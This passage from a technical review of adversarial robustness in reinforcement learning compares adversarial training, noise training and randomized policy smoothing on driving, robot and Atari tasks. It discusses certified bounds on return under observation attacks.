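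The IGCARL method trains the car against a learned adversary that earns a reward only when the car crashes. The adversary picks a target acceleration, and a 50-step gradient search looks for a false observation that makes the policy choose it. Two constraints protect the car's ordinary driving. The policy's action at the true observation must have a low estimated risk of collision, and its action at the false observation must stay close to its action at the true one. The strongest competitor, DARRL, is an earlier method that trains against attacks computed one step at a time.

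The table gives the percentage of successful turns, along with the average speed when there is no attack.

| Policy | Clean speed (m/s) | Clean | Attack, 0.01 | Attack, 0.03 | Attack, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, undefended | 13.11 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 35.4 | 6.5 |
| DARRL | 12.78 | 98.5 | 97.4 | 57.3 | 68.2 |
| IGCARL | 12.57 | 100.0 | 96.0 | 74.5 | 87.2 |

IGCARL makes the car about 4 per cent slower without reducing the number of successful turns, which is a small loss compared with its gain in robustness at the larger radii. At a radius of 0.01, the undefended policy does at least as well. The two defended policies did better at 0.05 than at 0.03, even though a larger radius allows every error that a smaller one does. Unless Fan and colleagues trained separate policies for each radius, the attack at 0.05 must have missed some of the most harmful errors.

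Fan and colleagues then replaced the attack with errors drawn uniformly from a sphere of radius 0.05. IGCARL's action never changed by more than 0.15, while DARRL's changed by more than 0.2 in a few cases. They conclude that DARRL's robustness doesn't carry over well to random noise.

That conclusion seems too strong. If the deviations are in metres per second squared, 0.2 is less than 3 per cent of the car's hardest braking. If they are instead on a policy output scale of −1 to 1, 0.2 is about 1.5 metres per second squared, which a passenger would notice. Fan and colleagues themselves expect discomfort rather than serious accidents. The comparison also lacks a noise-trained policy, so it shows that two kinds of adversarial training protect unequally against noise, but not whether noise training would protect better.

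The random test was also much milder than the attack. If each piece of information is one number, the policy receives 20 readings. A random error of ℓ2 length 0.05 changes a typical reading by about 0.01, while the attacker could change all 20 by 0.05 each. For a linear policy with equal weights, the attacker could shift the action about 20 times as far as the random error typically does.

In another test, they moved five observations along the policy's gradient and at right angles to it, and measured how much the action changed. Apart from IGCARL, undefended TD3 changed its actions least, yet it completed only 5 per cent of its turns under attack at 0.05. Noise training is supposed to work by making the policy less sensitive to small changes in its observations, but low sensitivity was not enough to protect the policy here.

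### Sensitivity that moves elsewhere

Adversarial training may also make a policy sensitive to changes that didn't affect it before. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021) compared ordinary Atari policies with policies trained using the SA regulariser. For each policy, it computed the smallest perturbation that changed the preferred action, with no pixel changing by more than 1/255, and measured the perturbation's spatial frequencies. High frequencies are fine grain that changes from pixel to pixel, while low frequencies are broad lighter or darker patches.

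In RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway, the perturbations that fooled the adversarially trained policies had more of their energy at low frequencies. Independent pixel noise is mostly high-frequency, so these policies may perform well with a grainy camera but badly under shadows or uneven lighting. This prediction is an inference from the smallest computed perturbations, which are far more carefully shaped than a real shadow.

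Zhang and colleagues had certified every action of one Freeway policy against all errors of up to 1/255, but Korkmaz found errors within that limit that changed the action. A correct certificate rules this out for the network it covers, so Korkmaz may have tested a different network, perhaps one trained with the gradient-search version of the regulariser, which does not provide certificates.

Korkmaz's second experiment set one pixel at a time to zero and recorded how much value the policy lost by its own estimate if the missing pixel changed its action. The results form a map of the pixels that matter. To measure how concentrated each map was, Korkmaz divided its ℓ1 norm by its ℓ2 norm. This is the same ratio that determines how much stronger a worst-case error is than random noise for a linear policy, and its square gives a rough count of influential inputs. Applied to Korkmaz's figures,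 for images of 7,056 pixels, it gives:

| Game | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 2,890 | 420 |
| RoadRunner | 1,100 | 130 |
| BankHeist | 1,480 | 24 |
| Pong | 2,480 | 4 |

Adversarial training concentrated the sensitivity in far fewer pixels. For small errors, that should narrow the gap between the effects of random noise and worst-case noise. But relying on a few very influential pixels could be a problem if one of them fails or is covered by dirt, since a dead pixel is a much larger error than 1/255. The ratio measures only how concentrated the sensitivity is, so total sensitivity could have gone up or down.

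Korkmaz suggests that adversarial training moves a policy's weak points away from the parts of the image that matter for playing. In Freeway, the ordinary policy was sensitive to pixels along its route across the road, while the adversarially trained one was sensitive to a grid of pixels unrelated to the route. RoadRunner fits the idea less well, because the ordinary policy was already sensitive to a part of the screen the player can't enter.

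### Training time and extra parts

Noise training adds almost nothing to an ordinary training program. The adversarial methods need the following in addition to the policy and its usual critic:

| Method | Extra networks to train | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Noise training | None | Random draws |
| SA regulariser | None | A search or computed bounds for each state |
| ATLA | Adversary and its critic | Separate episodes for the adversary |
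| WocaR | Worst-case critic | Bounds on the policy's output and a search for the worst action |
| IGCARL | Adversary and its critics | 50 gradient steps for each false observation |
| Reward-preserving attacks | Two critics for choosing the size | One gradient and 40 estimated returns at each step |

Adversarial training also needs more tuning because it has more settings. For reward-preserving attacks, the appendix reports a grid search over α and two size limits for each of three attacks. Noise training needs a search too, but each trial takes less compute.

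Liang and colleagues say that ATLA and PA-ATLA require about twice the computation and twice the experience. Their own method, WocaR, trains no attacker. It needed half as many steps as the ATLA methods on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and three-quarters as many on Ant. Compared with the best earlier method, it cut training time by 50 per cent on the first three robots and 32 per cent on Ant.

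On Atari, all methods trained for 6 million frames on the same hardware. SA-DQN took about 35 hours, WocaR about 18, and RADIAL-DQN, which trains the network on computed bounds, about 17. These times are all for adversarial methods, so they don't show how much time noise training would save.

On Hopper, Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary PPO for 2 million steps and ATLA for 5 million. At half of ATLA's total, WocaR would need roughly 2.5 million steps, close to the number for ordinary PPO, though each WocaR step takes more computation.

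WocaR also avoids the loss of the learning signal, because the policy collects its experience without an attack and can practise whole episodes from the start. The policy's objective accounts for the worst case through two separately weighted terms, the second critic's estimate and a penalty on the largest change in action within the radius. However, the critic has to evaluate actions that an attacker might cause but the policy has rarely tried, so its estimates of the worst case may be poor.

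The loss in clean performance was modest. In BankHeist, ordinary deep Q-learning scored 1308 without an attack, compared with 1245 for SA-DQN, 1220 for WocaR and 1178 for RADIAL-DQN. In Pong, all four had a perfect clean score. Under the strongest attack tested in BankHeist, at a radius of 3/255, WocaR scored 754 and ordinary deep Q-learning scored 102.

Saving computation is therefore a good reason to choose noise over ATLA, but a weaker reason to choose it over WocaR. One ATLA run on Hopper uses as many steps as two and a half runs of noise training at different noise scales.

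## Noise kept on at deployment and the guarantees it gives

The comparisons so far depend on which attacks researchers tried. If the policy keeps adding random noise to its observations at deployment, researchers can make a stronger claim by proving a lower bound on its return under every attack of a given size, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

A policy that keeps its observation noise on at deployment is a *smoothed policy*. At each step it adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every reading in the observation, which an attacker may already have altered, and acts on the result.

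Suppose Hopper's torso leans at 0.10 and an attacker reports 0.11. With noise of σ = 0.1 added, the policy acts on a number drawn from a bell curve centred on 0.11 instead of 0.10. The two curves overlap by 96 per cent, so the attacker can change the probability of any action by at most 4 percentage points, however sharply the network's output varies with its input. A policy that had noise only during training acts on exactly 0.11, where its network might output something quite different than at 0.10.

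### A bound on the return

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, extended this reasoning to whole episodes. Their attacker can add an error of ℓ2 length up to ε at each of H steps. The p-th percentile of the return under attack is then at least as high as the p′-th percentile under the policy's own noise alone, where

p′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√H/σ).

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For the median, p is 0.5 and Φ⁻¹(p) is zero. With σ = 0.1 and ε = 0.005, the formula gives:

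| Steps H | ε√H/σ | The median under attack is at least this percentile under noise alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 | 44th |
| 100 | 0.50 | 31st |
| 500 | 1.12 | 13th |
| 1000 | 1.58 | 6th |

This guarantee is useful at 100 steps but may not be at 1000, the length of a full Hopper episode. If the noise alone makes Hopper fall early in one episode out of ten, the 6th-percentile episode ends in an early fall, and the bound guarantees only that the median attacked episode will be no worse than that.

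The bound weakens with √H because small errors become easier to detect over many readings. A constant error of ε is hard to detect from one noisy reading, but the average of H readings has a standard deviation of only σ/√H, so the error shifts that average by ε√H/σ standard deviations. A policy with memory could react to this shift, and the bound has to cover the most harmful reaction possible.

Computing the bound requires no attack and no access to the policy's weights. Wu and colleagues ran the smoothed policy for 10,000 episodes, sorted the returns and took the required percentile, with an allowance for sampling error. The number of episodes limits the size of the attacks the bound can cover. With 10,000 episodes and 95 per cent confidence, p′ has to be at least about 0.0003, so ε√H can't exceed about 3.4σ. For their 500-step Atari episodes, this limits ε to about 0.15σ.

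Wu and colleagues also derived a bound on the average return, which subtracts about 0.8 × ε√H/σ times the range of possible returns. With the same σ and ε, that is 40 per cent of the range at 100 steps and more than the whole range at 1000. They consider this bound too loose to be useful in practice.

The percentile bound depends on how well the policy performs under its own noise, which noise training improves. But the guarantee comes from the noise at deployment, so switching that noise off removes the guarantee, even if the policy was trained with noise.

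### An attacker who reacts to the noise

The proof in CROP assumes that the attacker's errors don't depend on the noise the policy has already drawn, but a real attacker can watch the robot. If the noise makes Hopper overestimate its forward lean, the attacker can infer this from its torques and choose the next error to make matters worse. The observations then no longer follow a bell curve shifted by a fixed amount, so the proof fails. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their bound doesn't apply to an attacker who adapts this way.

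*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) proves a bound that does cover this attacker. Each error may depend on all earlier states, observations, actions and noise. The attacker has a budget B for the whole episode rather than a limit at every step, and B caps the ℓ2 length of all the errors joined into one vector. The attacker can therefore leave Hopper's observations unchanged in mid-air and use the entire budget on landings.

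If the smoothed policy reaches a certain return with probability at least p when nobody attacks, it still does so under attack with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

The proof has three steps:

1. Replace an attacker who makes random choices with one who doesn't. At least one of the possible choices does as much harm as the average, so a fixed rule can be at least as damaging.
2. Move the whole budget to a single reading at the first step. Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction, so the worst possible effect of an error depends only on its length. Working backwards from the end of the episode, the proof merges the errors at successive steps without changing that worst effect.
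3. Solve the one-dimensional problem that remains. Consider a game that the policy wins if its noisy reading stays below a threshold. If it wins with probability p under noise alone, the threshold must lie Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above the true reading. An error of B reduces this distance by B/σ.

In the game from the third step, the attacker causes exactly the loss that the formula allows, so the bound can't be improved without assumptions about the task. Using the whole budget on the first reading would probably be a poor attack in Hopper, but the bound must hold for every possible game.

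An attacker limited to ε at each step can apply a total perturbation of at most B = ε√H over the episode. Putting that value into the formula gives the same percentile bound as CROP, so Kumar and colleagues' theorem shows that the CROP formula also holds against an adaptive attacker, as long as the policy draws fresh noise at every step. With the σ and ε from the table, if Hopper finishes 90 per cent of its episodes under noise alone, it finishes at least 78 per cent under attack at 100 steps and at least 38 per cent at 1000.

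Both results hold even if the policy does not respond smoothly and the task does not tolerate mistakes, as long as the errors the attacker introduces stay within an ℓ2 limit.

### Guarantees in four small tasks

Kumar and colleagues tested their method on Pong, Freeway, CartPole, where the policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and Mountain Car, where it drives a weak car up a hill. They trained each policy with noise, kept the noise on after training, and estimated the policy's guaranteed average return from 10,000 episodes.

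In Pong and CartPole, the smoothed policy's guaranteed return was higher than the return an undefended policy earned under attack. This is strong evidence that smoothing helps, because the guarantee holds for every attack, while the undefended policy was tested against only one. But the experiments didn't include an adversarially trained policy, so they can't show which defence is better.

The Pong result also comes from a shortened game that ends after one point, typically about 100 steps. In the full game, which is played to 21 points, the guarantee was no longer useful. The bound allows for the possibility that a single error could ruin all later rewards, but in Pong each point is almost independent of the ones before it. An attacker would need a larger total budget to affect many points, while the amount of noise the policy can tolerate stays the same.

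An attack that Kumar and colleagues designed for smoothed policies did much less damage than the bound allows. They couldn't tell whether the bound is pessimistic for these games or the attack was weak. Smoothed policies are hard to attack because the attacker has to plan for noise it hasn't seen. The attack averaged over 128 possible noise draws, but the policy acts on only one.

CartPole also provides some evidence that extra readings make a policy easier to attack. Four numbers describe the state completely, so a policy can balance the pole using only the latest observation. Kumar and colleagues trained one undefended policy this way and another on the last five observations, or 20 numbers. The second was much more vulnerable.

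This fits the linear calculation, and here the task stayed the same. However, each false observation remained in the second policy's input for five steps, so the attacker could also gain more from each error.

### Averaging over thousands of noisy copies

CROP includes a second kind of smoothing, for policies that estimate a value for each action. At every step, the policy makes 10,000 noisy copies of its observation, averages each action's estimated value over them, and takes the action with the highest average. Averaging makes the values change gradually with the observation, so an attacker needs an error of at least a certain length to change the action.

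Let q₁ and q₂ be the averages for the best and second-best actions, rescaled so that the lowest possible value is 0 and the highest is 1. No error with an ℓ2 length below

r = (σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

can change the action. This length is the *certified radius* for that step, and it holds against adaptive attackers.

More noise doesn't always increase the radius. With σ = 0.1, q₁ = 0.6 and q₂ = 0.5, the radius is about 0.013. If doubling σ blurs the observation enough to lower q₁ to 0.54 while q₂ stays at 0.5, the radius drops to about 0.010 because the two actions are harder to tell apart.

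Wu and colleagues also used these radii to bound the return. Their algorithm explores every sequence of actions that an attacker could cause and reports the lowest total reward. Apart from a small chance of sampling error, this gives an absolute lower bound on the return rather than a bound on a percentile. But the algorithm requires a deterministic environment, covers only one starting state, and can take exponentially long. Some searches took four to five days, even though the Atari episodes were only 200 steps long.

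Averaging is also slow at deployment. Processing 10,000 noisy copies took between 2 and 9 seconds per step, while Hopper needs new torques every 0.008 seconds. A policy that draws noise once per step avoids this delay because all the extra computation happens before deployment.

### Nine training methods compared

Wu and colleagues applied these forms of smoothing to policies trained in nine different ways. This puts a noise-trained policy, which they call GaussAug, next to several kinds of adversarial training under the same deployment noise. The others include:

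- AdvTrain, which trains on five-step PGD attacks in half of the frames.
- SA-MDP (PGD) and SA-MDP (CVX), the versions of the SA regulariser based on gradient search and on linear bounds.
- RadialRL, which trains the network on computed worst-case bounds.
- GradDQN, the 2018 method of training on critic-based attacks, which did worse than no defence on Hopper.
- CARRL, which defends the policy at deployment by choosing the action whose value has the highest guaranteed minimum within the radius.

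(The remaining two are ordinary training and NoisyNet, which adds noise to the network's weights.)

In Freeway, RadialRL had the largest certified radius at every noise level up to σ = 1, where its radius was about 1.6. The radii of both SA-MDP policies kept growing with the noise and passed 2 at σ = 4. GaussAug's radius stayed small at every noise level, and its score without an attack fell quickly as σ increased. The best σ for both GaussAug and the ordinary policy was only about 0.1. GaussAug ranked below RadialRL, both SA-MDP policies and AdvTrain in the search for the lowest possible return.

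GaussAug was trained with noise of 0.005, 1/200 of the deployment noise at σ = 1. Wu and colleagues chose that scale because it gave the best results under attack for ordinary policies, but it may not suit a smoothed one. Kumar and colleagues trained their policies with noise and kept it on at deployment, which is the more natural test of noise training.

This mismatch can't fully explain GaussAug's poor results, because the SA-MDP and RadialRL policies trained only against errors of up to 1/255 per pixel and still tolerated far larger noise. Training on computed attacks wasn't enough either, since AdvTrain's radius also stayed small. The methods that did best in Freeway penalise the policy's worst response within a radius or train on bounds for that response.

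Results on Freeway may also overstate how robust these methods are. The pixels range from 0 to 1, so noise with a standard deviation of 4 obscures any single frame. Averaging 10,000 noisy copies may recover some of the information, but the policies may also have learned to move forward almost regardless of their observations. Such a policy could score reasonably well because the game is about crossing a road, and attacks on its observations would have little effect.

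The certified radii were all much smaller in Pong, which requires the policy to follow the ball. SA-MDP (CVX) did best, and nearly every method worked best with σ between 0.01 and 0.03. The absolute bounds on return were above zero only for small amounts of noise and weak attacks.

The radius in Pong was small while the ball flew towards the opponent and grew rapidly as the ball came back, when the best action was worth much more than the others. The policy was therefore hardest to mislead when a wrong move would have done the most harm. A bound on return that requires every action to stay the same does not capture this advantage, because it fails as soon as an attacker can change any action, even if the change is harmless.

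### CartPole and Highway

The other two environments have far fewer inputs. CartPole has four, and Highway, a simulated drive on a multi-lane road, has 25. If the linear calculation is a good guide, noise training should come closer to adversarial training in these environments. Wu and colleagues compared all nine methods on both.

In CartPole, the methods were indistinguishable when σ was small. GaussAug did as well as the adversarial methods, but no better than ordinary training, which already tolerated noise well. As σ grew towards 0.1, CARRL gained an advantage, though AdvTrain and GradDQN also tolerated the larger noise, and RadialRL sometimes had better bounds on return than CARRL.

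GradDQN nevertheless had the lowest absolute bound on return of all nine, below even ordinary training. Its actions were stable under noise, but the remaining errors still substantially reduced its return. The searches covered only ten steps in CartPole and Highway, so they provide little evidence about errors that build up over time.

In Highway, CARRL did best with little noise. With more noise, SA-MDP (PGD) had the most stable actions and RadialRL had the highest bounds on return. GaussAug didn't lead on any of these measures.

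The CartPole results are consistent with the prediction that noise is enough when there are few inputs, but CartPole is an easy test because there was little for a defence to improve. The Highway results support the prediction less. GaussAug's small training noise may have limited its performance in both environments.

### From ℓ2 to ℓ∞

These guarantees rarely cover the ℓ∞ attacks used in most of the experiments on robots and games. An error of 0.075 in each of Hopper's 11 readings has an ℓ2 length of about 0.25. Over 1000 steps, errors of this size require a budget of 7.9. To keep B/σ at 0.5, where the median is bounded by the 31st percentile, the policy would need noise about 16 times as large as the readings' natural variation, and no policy could hop with that much noise.

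The problem is worse with images. An error of 1/255 in every pixel of an 84 by 84 frame is invisible, but its ℓ2 length is 0.33. Over 100 steps the budget is 3.3, which would require a σ of 6.6 on pixels that range from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.1, the formula gives essentially no guarantee.

The certified radius for a single action avoids the factor of √H, and in Freeway it was large enough to cover such errors. It could not have been large enough in Pong, because with 10,000 noisy copies and the confidence level that Wu and colleagues used, the radius can't exceed about 2.25σ, which is 0.07 at σ = 0.03.

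A smoothed Pong policy may withstand ℓ∞ attacks in practice, but the bound doesn't guarantee it, so a comparison with adversarial training would again have to rely on the attacks tested.

### The price of the noise

Smoothing adds noise to a policy's observations in every episode, whether or not anyone attacks it. Both smoothing and adversarial training tend to reduce clean return, but an adversarially trained policy can act on exact readings when they are available. A smoothed Hopper has to balance using noisy readings even when its sensors are perfect.

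More noise makes B/σ smaller, which strengthens the guarantee, but it also lowers the returns that the guarantee is calculated from. The best σ therefore depends on the expected attack. For an SA-MDP (CVX) policy on Freeway under attacks of length 0.001, Wu and colleagues could guarantee 3 points at σ = 0.005 but only 1 point with much larger noise. The smaller σ may guarantee nothing against stronger attacks.

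S-DQN and S-PPO, two methods from 2024, train policies specifically for smoothing, with the aim of reducing this cost.

### Training for a better guarantee

In September 2026, *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* showed that the training objective can also raise the guarantee. It replaces the average return with an *exponential utility*,

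(1/β) log E[exp(β × return)],

where a negative β makes unreliable returns count for less. For small β, this is roughly the average return plus β/2 times its variance. At β = −0.6, a policy that always earns 5 has a utility of 5. One that earns 0 or 10 with equal probability has the same average, but its utility is only about 1.2.

The paper derives lower bounds on this utility for smoothed policies. It considers every distribution of episodes within a certain statistical distance of the unattacked one, a set that includes every distribution the attacker can cause. Finding the worst distribution in that set reduces to a convex problem with two unknowns.

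Policies trained to avoid risk generally had higher guarantees than policies trained on the average return, even when the guarantee was for the average return. The effect was clearest at larger attack budgets and appeared in Lunar Lander (a simulated spacecraft landing), CartPole and a machine maintenance problem. But too much caution lowered the guarantees. In Lunar Lander, they improved as β went from −0.3 to −0.7 and then fell at −0.8.

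The maintenance problem suggests why. A machine gradually wears out, and the policy must decide when to repair it. A repair costs 2, but waiting until the machine reaches its worst condition costs 5. A cautious policy repairs earlier, so a slightly wrong reading is less likely to make it wait too long. An extremely cautious policy spends too much on repairs. The car that drove well below its speed limit was safer for a similar reason, but the maintenance policy got its margin without attacks in training.

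The size of the benefit is uncertain because some of the attack budgets were very large compared with the noise. In Lunar Lander, σ was 0.05 and the budgets went up to 1. At a budget of 0.2, Kumar and colleagues' formula guarantees only that the median return under attack is at least the 0.003rd percentile of returns under noise alone. At larger budgets, a higher guarantee may mean little more than that the policy did less badly in its very worst noisy episodes.

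The paper also assumes that the attacker alters only the first observation. The theorem in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* justifies this assumption for ℓ2 attacks. It also covers the ℓ1 attacks in the experiments, because an error's ℓ2 length is never greater than its ℓ1 length. The paper's general framework also includes norms between ℓ2 and ℓ∞, though not ℓ∞ itself. Under these norms, an attacker can do more by spreading errors over many steps, so the assumption could make a guarantee too optimistic.
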